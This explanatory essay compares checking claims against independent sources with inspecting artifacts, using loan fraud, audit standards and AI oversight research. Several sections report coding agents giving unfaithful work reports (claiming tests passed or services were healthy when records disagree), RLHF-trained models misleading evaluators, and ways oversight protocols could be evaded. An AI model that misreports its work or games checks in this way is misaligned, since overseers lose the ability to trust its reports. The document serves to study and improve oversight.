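# Checking AI outputs against independent sources instead of inspecting them

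## What it means to check a claim at its source

A source check tests a claim by asking whoever recorded the fact, instead of studying the document or statement offered as proof. For example, a lender writes to a borrower's employer, and an auditor writes to a client's bank. People who supervise AI systems now face the same choice between studying an output and checking its source, because AI systems produce code, citations, research findings and accounts of their own work that look right even when they are wrong.

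### One loan application

A mortgage applicant states that she earns $6,000 a month and attaches a payslip. The payslip is the artifact, which she submits as evidence, and her statement about her income is the claim it is meant to support. Whether the payslip is genuine does not determine whether the claim is true. A genuine payslip doesn't support the claim if she left that job last week, and even a crude forgery might state her income correctly.

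Inspection means judging a claim by examining the artifact, by eye or with software. Sexton (2026), in *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*, described how Ocrolus, a company that analyses documents for mortgage lenders, checks three things. It checks whether the earnings are consistent with the bottom line, whether an editing program or AI tool left traces in the file data, and whether the pixels show edits that may be too small for a tired reviewer to see. Andrii Patiutka, who founded the fraud-detection firm TrueDoc, gave a similar list in National Mortgage Professional's *Why AI-Generated Paystubs and Bank Statements* (2026). Year-to-date totals should move logically from one pay period to the next, and a single field that looks sharper than its surroundings may have been added later. Both firms sell inspection, and both concede that a mark on a document often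 has an innocent explanation, since borrowers white out account numbers for privacy, scan documents and merge PDFs.

The lender could also check the payroll system for what she was paid. That system is a source of record, meaning it holds the fact because it was involved in the event or recorded it. A bank ledger that recorded the wages arriving is another. A source check establishes the claim from a source of record, or by recomputing it, without relying on the artifact, so the quality of a forgery doesn't affect the result.

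The lender needs an independent channel to the source, meaning a route on which the party being checked cannot alter what is sent. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, provides one with a paper form, the *Request for Verification of Employment* (1996). The lender fills in its part, has the applicant sign, and sends the form straight to the employer, who enters the pay figures and sends it straight back. The lender also certifies that neither the applicant nor any other interested party has handled the request. For second mortgages, the borrower may carry the form to the employer, who must still mail it directly to the lender. This protects the answer but gives the borrower some say over who receives the request. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* still lets lenders use the form, though Fannie Mae now also runs an electronic validation service.

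Coverage is the share of cases, or of claims within a case, for which a source check is possible. A self-employed borrower has no payroll department to ask. Even for a salaried borrower, the Fannie Mae form has a box headed "Probability of Continued Employment", where the employer can only offer an opinion because no record contains the answer.

A false pass is a false claim that a check accepts, and asking the employer can produce one just as reading a payslip can. Fannie Mae's 2020 guide, *Best practices for income and employment verifications*, describes a borrower whose employment form showed a vice president of operations earning $306,000 a year. The borrower's sister owned the company that filled in the form. The company dated from January 2019 and had one driver, yet the form gave the borrower's pay for 2017 and 2018. A new verification found that the borrower was a janitor earning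 about $4,000 a month. The lender's source check had produced one more artifact to inspect, a form full of suspiciously round numbers.

### One test log

Suppose a research group asks an AI agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a data-processing program. The agent returns the message "I ran the tests and all passed", followed by a log with test names, timings and a total. The log is the artifact, and the claim is that the tests ran and passed. A language model can easily write such a log without running any tests, so reading it closely gives only weak evidence for the claim. The source of record is the command history on the machine where the tests would have run, provided that the agent cannot write to that history. The group can also run the tests itself.

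Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37.24% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Outright invention seems to be the smaller part of the problem. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported a live service as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of an older version. Authenticating the logs would not have exposed either error, because the logged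 events were real but did not support the agents' claims.

Other counts are lower. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small repositories, each with a shortcut that looks like finished work. In 12 runs, most configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and the two named as doing so did it twice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer visibly objected. That share is growing, while the overall rate of such episodes is falling. These results do not conflict with the 37%, because they measure different things. The 37% includes miscounts that changed little, and Tang and colleagues could see only the errors that a developer noticed and complained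 about.

Exactly what the agent claimed also matters. Under the grading instructions in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, an agent makes a knowingly unsupported claim if it reports that a check ran or passed when the records show that the check never ran. An agent that accurately reports passing the visible tests is honest under the same instructions, even if a hidden test later fails.

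### Scalable oversight and fluent output

Scalable oversight is the field's name for methods of supervising AI systems that outperform their human supervisors at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it in roughly those terms in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it more generally as enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. In an older sense, from 2016, the term referred to making limited human attention go far enough. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. Reviewers who lack either the ability or the time to follow an argument will tend to judge it by how it looks.

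How a text looks used to be some evidence of whether to trust it. People treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, which is reasonable as long as polish takes effort that careless or dishonest writers tend not to make. Forgery used to take effort too. The mortgage attorney Peter Idziak told Sexton that altering a bank statement once took a graphic designer and now takes a chatbot. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) tested whether 81 people could tell fluent falsehoods from true text without any other signal. They gave the falsehoods a mean score of 6.28 and the true text 5.78, a difference well within chance. The result gives no sign that readers can tell the difference, though a null result from 81 people does not prove that they can't.

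Training can make inspection less reliable. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on the approval of people who inspect their outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers before and after such training. On question answering, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward signal and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models became more convincing when wrong without getting better at the tasks, as one would expect if they are rewarded for passing inspection. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often.

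Inspection can still work, at least when the model is merely unreliable and not deceptive. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a more knowledgeable model, and experts or a trusted answer key score the result only at the end. Participants relied mainly on conversation with an assistant they knew was unreliable. They were still about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they were unaided. However, the results covered only four people per task, answering multiple-choice questions with a 2022 model that had no particular incentive to deceive them.

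### Source checks and second opinions

People use "independent verification" to mean asking the source, recomputing the result, or showing the same output to a second judge. Only the first two check the claim at its source.

Auditors have long had to distinguish between these procedures. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, separately defines inspection, confirmation (an outside party writes directly to the auditor), recalculation, and reperformance (the auditor independently repeats a procedure). It does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. It also covers electronic information that a company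 receives from an outside source and forwards to the auditor. Because this information passes through the company, the auditor has to test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented changes.

A recomputation counts as a source check only if it starts from inputs that the party being checked did not control. A lender who adds up the figures on a payslip is still only inspecting it, because the borrower supplied the figures and a forger can make them add up. For the research group, this means running its own copy of the tests on the delivered code, because an agent that had weakened the tests could truthfully report that the code passed them.

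A second opinion, such as a second underwriter reading the same payslip or a second AI model reading the first one's log, can be useful because the first reader may have been tired or careless. But if a forgery has no visible flaw, neither reader can find one, so the two will tend to err on the same cases. These correlated errors make the second check less useful than it seems. Under *AS 1105*, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. Second opinions are still tempting. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who sees "really no choice but to ask another astra" (Astra is an OpenAI model) to read what the first one produced.

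*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five AI models could judge from transcripts of simulated customer-service conversations whether the agent had succeeded. An agent might, for example, announce a refund that the database did not contain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. The judges gave credit for confident closing language. When everything the agent wrote was removed, leaving the customer's requests and the system's responses, which are much closer to a source of record, the best judge reached 0.605.

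So a reader needs to be able to use the records as well as have access to them. Advani's judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare reports with the recorded actions behind them. It caught 59.71% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 86.98% when given a procedure that checked each claim against the records. An AI model did the reading in both studies, so a supervisor learns very little from hearing that an AI checked a report. The supervisor needs to know what the AI looked at and who could have altered that material.

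The distinction applies to human checkers too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers with an AI-written explanation caught fewer errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which raters given search results and evidence snippets did not rely too heavily on the AI, but raters also given its verdict and confidence score did.

### The open question

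PYMNTS's *AI Cracked the Mortgage Verification System*, a trade-press article about Australian lenders who want direct access to tax data, makes the strongest case for source checks. It argues that income confirmed from the tax authority's payroll system cannot be fabricated, unlike a payslip. Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, reported the related claim that inspecting documents no longer works. The claim came from an executive of a credit bureau, which has an interest in lenders buying data.

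Inspection can help find false claims, and source checks can fail. Fannie Mae's guide describes a nail technician with a stated salary of $95,400, whose tax transcript showed wages of $9,102 from a different employer. The transcript was conclusive, but the warning signs also included round numbers and an odd pay history on the employment form. Advani found that a simple classifier, trained on the wording of conversations, caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged a tenth of all conversations for review, against 13% for the best AI judge. This was a form of inspection, although half the flags were false alarms and the classifier had learned from cases already settled by checking the database. A source check can fail if the person it reaches is not independent, such as the borrower's sister. Source checks can also leave gaps in coverage, and false claims may then move to the cases that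 nobody can check, which is called displacement.

The question is when a source check catches false claims that inspection misses, how much it costs, and which claims neither method can settle. Probability theory can predict when checking a second source should work better than closer inspection, but only under assumptions that may not hold in a lending office or a laboratory. In experiments, researchers know the right answers in advance and can isolate a cause, although the tasks are usually simpler than real ones. Loan data cover real money and many borrowers, but lenders choose which loans to verify, so a difference in defaults may reflect that choice rather than the check. Forms, standards and purchasing rules show what organisations found workable enough to require, but they don't prove that the requirements prevented fraud. Case reports can prove that a kind of failure happens and trace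 how, but they can't show how often it happens.

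## Theory: when a second source beats a closer look

A lender whose reviewer has just passed a payslip wants to know how likely the income claim still is to be false. That depends on how many false claims arrived in the first place, and on whether the check treats false claims differently from true ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. In odds form it reads:

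odds that a passed claim is false = odds before the check × (chance that a false claim passes ÷ chance that a true claim passes)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the likelihood ratio. When it is near 0, a pass is strong evidence that the claim is true. When it is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. So once forged payslips pass as often as genuine ones, inspection is worthless, and being stricter doesn't help. A reviewer who rejects half of the genuine payslips and half of the forged ones turns away many honest people, and the remaining payslips are just as likely to be forged as before.

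### A thousand applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply. Fifty state a false income and attach a forged payslip, and the other 950 state their true income and attach a genuine one. An inspector who catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine payslips passes, on average, 5 false applications and 902.5 true ones. About 0.55% of the applications that pass are false, compared with 5% of those submitted.

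Now suppose forgers get better tools and the same inspector catches only 5% of their work. Then 47.5 forgeries pass alongside the 902.5 genuine files, and the false share is back at 5%. The lender still rejects 50 applications, but 47.5 of those are genuine. If the inspector caught no forgeries and still rejected 5% of genuine files, the false share would rise to 5.2%, slightly higher than with no inspection.

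Suppose a source check covers 80% of applicants, passes 2% of the false claims it examines and rejects no genuine file. If forgers are spread evenly, 40 of the 50 fall within its coverage and 0.8 of those get through. The other 10 pass because the source doesn't cover them. That leaves 10.8 false claims among 960.8 accepted files, or about 1.1%.

With these numbers, the good inspector leaves fewer false claims than the source check. The two break even when the inspector catches about 79% of forgeries, and below that rate the source check leaves fewer. The source check also turns away no honest applicants. Gaps in coverage account for 10 of the 10.8 false claims it leaves. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% would remove 4.9 of them, while halving the false-pass rate to 1% would remove 0.4.

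Forgers may not stay evenly spread, though. A borrower who learns that the lender can query payroll systems might claim to be self-employed. If all 50 forgers move to the uncovered fifth, all 50 pass, and they make up about 21% of the 240 people there. How many forgers move in practice is an empirical question, but if half of the 40 covered forgers do, the source check loses about half of what it gained.

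| Check | False claims passed | True claims passed | False share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Inspection that catches 90% | 5 | 902.5 | 0.55% |
| Inspection that catches 5% | 47.5 | 902.5 | 5% |
| Source check, forgers spread evenly | 10.8 | 950 | 1.1% |
| Source check, half of the covered forgers move | 30.4 | 950 | 3.1% |
| Source check, all forgers move | 50 | 950 | 5% (21% in the uncovered group) |

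Even if displacement is complete, the lender now knows that the false claims are all among the 240 applicants without payroll records. It can lend to the 760 covered applicants on ordinary terms and ask more of the rest. But 190 of the 240 are honest, and they would face the extra demands only because no payroll system holds their income.

### Two checks that miss the same cases

The lender could hire a second inspector instead. If each inspector misses a share *p* of forgeries, the share that both miss is

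*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one inspector's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always miss the same forgeries. The formula is just the definition of correlation rearranged. For events that either happen or don't, correlation is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

If each inspector misses 10% of forgeries, together they miss 1% when the correlation ρ between their misses is 0, and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. Out of 50 forgeries, they miss an average of 0.5 in the first case and nearly three in the second. The second inspector helps only by catching forgeries that the first one missed. At ρ = 0.5, the second inspector catches 90% of all forgeries but only 45% of the ones the first missed.

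Whether a third inspector would help depends on why the misses coincide. Suppose that 5.3% of forgeries have no visible flaw, and that each inspector independently misses 5% of the others. Each inspector then misses 10% overall, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Even a hundred such inspectors would still pass the 5.3% that have no visible flaw.

A source check should have a low correlation with inspection because it fails for different reasons, such as a stale record or an accomplice at the employer. This is the main reason to add one, but a low correlation isn't guaranteed. The borrower whose sister's company filled in the employment form could presumably have obtained a matching payslip from the same company, and then one fraud would defeat both checks. Models from different makers may also make the same mistakes, so when AI models check one another, ρ can only be determined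 by measuring it.

### Paying to learn the truth

A checker would always ask the source if asking cost nothing. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out what two parties should agree to when verification is costly. In his model, a firm's owner sees what a project earned but the investor does not. Verification reveals the earnings without error but uses up resources. Before the project starts, the two agree on what the owner will pay at each level of earnings and which levels require verification.

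The contract must give the owner a reason to report earnings honestly. The payment has to be the same for all unverified earnings, because otherwise the owner would report whichever unverified figure required the smallest payment. When earnings are verified, the payment plus the cost of verification must be less than that fixed amount, or the owner would have no reason to request verification. Townsend proved, under some conditions on costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract requires verification only when earnings are low. Suppose an owner promises to pay 100. If the project earns 150 or 300, she pays 100 and nobody checks the books. If she reports earnings of 60, auditors check them for a fee of 10, and the investor gets at most 50.

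This is ordinary debt with bankruptcy. The same mathematics gives insurance with a deductible, where the insurer doesn't verify small losses because policyholders can't claim for them.

Applied to checking in general, the model supports verifying claims that benefit the person making them. A loan applicant benefits from reporting a high income, so the direction of checking reverses, and an applicant who reports an income too low to qualify needs no check. Likewise, an AI agent's report that the tests failed would need less checking than a report that they all passed, provided the supervisor has correctly judged which report the agent had an incentive to give.

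Even verifying every suspect report is more than the checker needs to do. Townsend showed, for a case with two possible levels of earnings, that the parties can do better by verifying a low report only some of the time. If verification is certain, a liar ends up strictly worse off than an honest owner, so the probability of verification can be lowered while owners are still better off reporting honestly. He called this result "a major criticism" of his own fixed scheme.

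A simplified version shows how larger penalties reduce the need for checks. Suppose someone gains *G* from an undetected lie and loses *L* if caught, and the checker verifies each claim with probability π. If they care only about the average outcome, they will stay honest when π is at least *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If the lie is worth $10,000 and the penalty is $90,000, checking one claim in ten is enough. With a penalty of $990,000, it takes only one in a hundred. In Townsend's model, if there is no limit to how badly off the liar can end up, the probability of checking can approach zero but can't reach it, because with no checks nothing would deter lying.

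Economists later studied a tax authority that can observe a person's income at a cost. In very general circumstances, the authority does best by auditing some reports at random and rewarding taxpayers whose audited reports prove truthful. The reward widens the gap between the payoffs from honesty and lying without the threat of ruinous penalties. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, considered a checker who hands out a divisible good to people who all want as much as possible, and whose fixed capacity allows audits of only some of them. The best scheme again uses random audits, targeted at particular reports. Because auditing is scarce, the checker also has to distort how much people receive to keep them honest, which makes the allocation worse even when nobody lies.

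A penalty can replace a check only if several conditions hold. The liar must have enough to lose, which a borrower close to bankruptcy may not. Audits must rarely condemn honest people, since a penalty large enough to allow very few audits is also large enough to ruin someone over a clerical error. And the checker must carry out the audits, even though it is tempting to skip them once everyone seems honest. Townsend supposed that a machine or urn, known to both sides, would decide when to verify.

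A 2% false-pass rate raises the required audit rate in the first example only from 10% to 10.2%. Gaps in coverage matter more, because if no source exists for a claim, the audit cannot catch a lie about it and no penalty will deter one.

*L* is harder to specify for an AI system. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but whether that prospect changes the model's behaviour depends on what training has made it pursue. Random checks are useful even without deterrence, because a supervisor who verifies 100 randomly chosen reports out of 1,000 can estimate how many of the other 900 are false.

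### Proofs for a weak verifier

The interactive proof, from computer science, is closely related to the random audit but needs no penalty. A powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim by answering its questions. An honest prover should nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover, however clever, should have more than a small, known chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness).

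Checking a matrix product is a simple example, though it takes only one message from the prover. The prover claims that a large table of numbers *C* is the product of tables *A* and *B*. Redoing the multiplication is slow. Freivalds' check instead picks a random column *x* of zeros and ones, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times *x*. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time. Using five independent random columns lowers that limit to about 3%, and using twenty lowers it to about one in a million. The verifier never looks at how the prover got *C*, but it does need its own copies of *A* and *B*, so the check is a fast form of recomputation.

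### Questioning a language model about a schedule

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat a person as the verifier and a large language model (LLM) as the prover. Their running example is a conference schedule that an LLM has drawn up and presented as free of conflicts. Before the conversation, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records herself.

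If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, checking a requirement drawn at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*. A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most 1 − 1/*J*, whatever the LLM outputs. If the organizer carries out a check correctly only with probability *c*, this bound rises to 1 − *c*/*J*.

She keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pass she divides the score by that bound, and after a single failure she rejects the claim. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. For a tolerance of 5%, the target is 20. If she runs out of rounds before reaching the target, she rejects the claim.

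When a claim is false, the score either grows by some factor or drops to zero, with probabilities that keep its average at or below 1. The guarantee follows because a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 20. Zhang and colleagues proved that this holds even if the LLM adapts its answers as it goes and the organizer stops whenever the target is reached.

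This 5% is the chance that a false schedule gets accepted. The chance that an accepted schedule is false, however, again depends on the starting odds. Suppose the review accepts 90% of sound schedules. If half of all incoming schedules are false, about 5.3% of the accepted ones will be false. If only one in twenty is false, about 0.3% of the accepted ones will be.

The drawback is the number of rounds. With 100 requirements, a 5% tolerance and an organizer who gets 90% of her checks right, the formula requires 332 passed checks. With that many checks, someone could go through the whole list three times. Each round also adds a chance that someone's mistake will make a sound schedule fail, so at 90% a round, the guaranteed chance of accepting it is almost zero.

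Random draws do much better when a false claim breaks many requirements. If every bad schedule broke at least ten of the 100 requirements, 32 passes would be enough.

Small checks can also beat one big one because people do them more accurately. In a matrix example, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person multiplying the matrices directly would get it right 93.8% of the time, which misses a 5% target for false acceptance. Five of Freivalds' checks, for the same total effort, lower the bound to 3.3%. But this advantage depends on assumed mental loads that no experiment has measured. Halving the load assumed for direct multiplication lowers its bound to 3.4%, which removes the advantage.

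In this protocol, the organizer checks the LLM's answers against the original records, which she holds and the LLM cannot alter. She also wrote the list of requirements without its help. This is a source check, but the LLM being checked points to the entries. If the records are wrong about when Lee is free, a schedule that double-books Lee can pass every round. The bound on human error must also hold when the LLM gives accurate answers in a deliberately confusing form, and a person's average success rate doesn't establish that. Follow-up questions that the conversation suggests add no assurance by themselves. If a coin flip decides each round whether she follows a hunch or makes a random draw, each pass provides about half as much assurance as it would if she always drew at random.

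Without prescribed checks, the results were much less dependable. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model questioned another freely and then accepted or rejected its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 14.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers unchanged, and 66.9% of its right ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.22, so acceptance was some evidence that an answer was right. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25.0% of its right ones. The ratio is above 1, and although the difference could be chance, acceptance gave no reason to believe the answer. When GPT-5.5 answered the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned it, this stronger pair's acceptance rates were 36.9% for wrong answers and 73.5% for right ones. Newer models may well do better,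 but none of these verifiers had records to consult or a rule for how much evidence was enough.

### Rewinding the prover

In other work, the verifier is a program that can consult human judgment sparingly. Computer scientists call a source consulted this way an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. A database can also be an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI, where a person would have to judge every passage. In an older proposal, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, and the guarantees assume that one of them is telling the truth. Chen and colleagues wanted a proof that works with a single untrusted prover.

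No such proof can exist for every computation, because if the final answer depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore restricted one of their main results to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false output then requires many false answers, so a random sample will probably include one. They argue that a task relying on human judgment ought to be robust, since people make mistakes, and that taking the majority answer from several people can make it robust.

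Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this cheaper by using something a lender can't do to a borrower. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and later restore it. The protocol goes roughly like this:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and prepares a record that includes every question to the oracle and every answer. It encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places, and keeps it instead of sending it.
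2. The verifier saves the prover's state at that moment.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state, asks for another symbol, and so on. The prover never remembers an earlier question, so it cannot tailor its answers and does no better than if it had fixed the record in advance.
4. From a limited number of symbols, and with further help from the prover, the verifier checks that the record is close to a valid run ending in the claimed output.
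5. The verifier picks some oracle calls at random, recovers the recorded questions and answers, and puts the same questions to the oracle itself.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so *t* random calls miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. This bound does not depend on the size of the computation.

Guan and colleagues tried this with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and a candidate digit, and outputs yes or no. The computation took the majority output over up to 67 million such views of one image. The verifier typically needed between 74 and 80 queries at every size, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation at the larger sizes.

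This is more a demonstration than a realistic test. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the computation was robust, and point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol is needed when later questions depend on earlier answers or the computation processes the answers further.

Robustness is a demanding assumption about claims as well as computations. The claim that the conference schedule meets all 100 requirements is not robust, because a single conflict makes it false, which is why that review needed so many rounds. The same is true of "All the tests passed." "About 80% of the answers were correct" is closer to robust, because a few wrong records barely change the figure.

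The proof treats the oracle as right by definition. The classifier in the experiment identified only 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly, and the proof establishes what the majority of its answers was, regardless of which digit is in the picture. With a human judge as the oracle, the proof would establish what follows from the judge's answers, including the mistaken ones. The verifier also needs an independent channel to the oracle.

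With rewinding, soundness also requires that the verifier rewind all the storage the prover can use. A model in a sealed test machine may have no storage beyond what the verifier rewinds, but an agent that can edit shared files or send email has many other places to save notes about earlier questions.

### How much fresh evidence a checker needs

These protocols reduce the verifier's work, but it still needs some access to the facts. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) calculates how much access an auditor needs to check a developer's figure, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmless. Let *g* be the margin between an error the auditor must tolerate and one she must catch. She needs on the order of 1/*g*² fresh cases but has to evaluate only about 1/*g* of them, because the developer evaluates the sample and she spot-checks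 the result. For a margin of five percentage points, ignoring constant factors, she would collect 400 cases and evaluate 20.

They also proved that further interaction cannot reduce the 400, except when the true share is close to 0% or 100%. The auditor can hand most of the evaluation to the party she is checking, but she must still collect the cases, and only after training ends. The developer must not change the model in the meantime. If both sides generate artificial cases from a shared random seed, about 20 are enough, but the result describes those artificial cases and is weaker evidence about real use. Disagreement over grading also limits the protocol's guarantee, which covers only margins wider than 6 percentage points when the two sides' graders differ by 3 points on average.

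A verifier sometimes cannot obtain even a modest sample. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) describes a customer who wants to verify a dataset before buying it but would need a considerable amount of its data to do so. For some tasks, changing what the customer has to establish reduces the requirement to a constant number of samples, regardless of the dataset's size. The main example is confirming that two distributions differ substantially, rather than that they match.

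## Experiments on spotting forged and machine-made documents

In the example of a thousand loan applications, inspection left fewer false claims than a source check if the inspector caught more than about 79% of forgeries. In experiments published in 2026, catch rates ranged from 0% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on which tool made the fake and whether the checker examined the document's appearance or the consistency of its contents.

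### What an inspector looks at

Inspection often starts with the file's metadata, which in a PDF includes the program that made it and when. If a payroll company supposedly issued a payslip in March but an editing program saved it last night, the lender has reason to question it. A forger can easily avoid this check by sending a screenshot, which contains none of that history, so National Mortgage Professional's article advises lenders to ask for the original PDF. Metadata checks can also fail without any effort from the forger. Burke and Burke (2026), in *2026 State of Document Fraud*, an annual report from the detection company Inscribe, say that the company's detection of AI-made documents worsened for part of 2025 because AI tools had changed the metadata they wrote.

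An inspector compares a document's fonts, spacing and layout with those of genuine documents from the same issuer, and looks for a field that differs from its neighbours. A forger can avoid most of these differences by altering a genuine document. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (*AIForge-Doc*, 2026) used two AI image tools to change one number on each of 4,061 genuine receipts and forms. An edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. None of the other tools they tried produced usable edits, so this ability was still uncommon when they built the collection.

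The contents should also agree with one another. Gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay, and a bank balance should follow from the transactions above it. Software can run these checks on every file, and *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could write the rules as code. But ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, made a fake receipt with ChatGPT in 20 seconds and noted that minor edits usually correct any sums that don't add up. A forger who changes only the name on a genuine statement doesn't have to touch the sums. Keeping a whole application consistent is more work, because every extra document adds numbers that have to match the others.

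An inspector with access to many applications can also look for reuse. According to Burke and Burke, websites sell editable bank statements for less than ten dollars. Some buyers change the name but not the transactions. If the same grocery purchases and running balances appear under five different names, at least four of the statements are false, however authentic they look. A forger can defeat this check by having an AI tool write new transactions for each statement. A small lender may never see the second copy, so companies that screen documents for many lenders have an advantage.

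Finally, developers can train programs called learned detectors on genuine and fake images to pick up traces too faint for people to see. The detector gives each image a score, and the user chooses the score above which an image counts as fake. *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind* (2026) describes how specialised detectors pick up faint traces that general-purpose multimodal models (language models that also read images) miss, while the general models cope better with unfamiliar kinds of document. Forgers can beat a learned detector by switching to a tool that it wasn't trained on.

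### How well people do

For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each reviewed one applicant's file of 42 to 47 statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents had taken genuine documents and replaced the holder's name, address and account numbers in every one, but left the amounts unchanged. The reviewers didn't know this. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) raised a concern that matched a real edit.

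Reviewers reported 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 where they had to compare one file with another. In all 14, the reviewer had noticed identifiers that disagreed, such as two different account numbers within one statement. Nobody noticed that the accounts on the payslips didn't match those on the bank statements. Reviewers also complained about appearance, such as transactions that looked cropped, but the genuine originals had the same features.

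Three reviewers, paid $25 or $30 each, can't represent a profession, and because every file was forged, the study gives no false-alarm rate. The forgeries were also careless. Of the 132 files, 101 contained an identifier that conflicted with something else, and Ren and colleagues knowingly left the mismatches in. Software that compared every identifier might have flagged most of these files, but honest applicants also have several accounts, and nobody measured how many of them it would flag. A forger could remove the conflicts by using the same replacement number throughout.

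Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) provide the best evidence on false alarms among ordinary people in *Can You Trust What You See?* They showed 136 people without forensic training 20 photographs each, of the kind people submit in consumer disputes. Half were genuine, and the rest came from six AI image generators. Participants were right 64.8% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% for the slowest, presumably because people spent longer on the hard images.

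Receipts produced the most false alarms. Participants called 51.3% of the genuine ones fake and accepted 29.1% of the fakes as genuine. They often cited creases and warped paper as signs of forgery, but real receipts also crease and warp when carried in a pocket. Telling participants to look harder for flaws would probably have caused more false alarms.

Detection depended even more on the generator than on the type of document. People caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reported that people identified 50.1% of documents that researchers had altered with a later model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, about the rate expected from guessing.

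### How well software does

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for inspection in *GPT4o-Receipt*. They had GPT-4o write the text of 935 receipts and an image model draw them, then mixed these with 300 genuine receipts. A Claude Sonnet model caught 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the genuine receipts. Thirty people rated only how realistic each image looked. If a score of 3 or less out of 5 counts as calling a receipt fake, they caught 77.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the genuine receipts.

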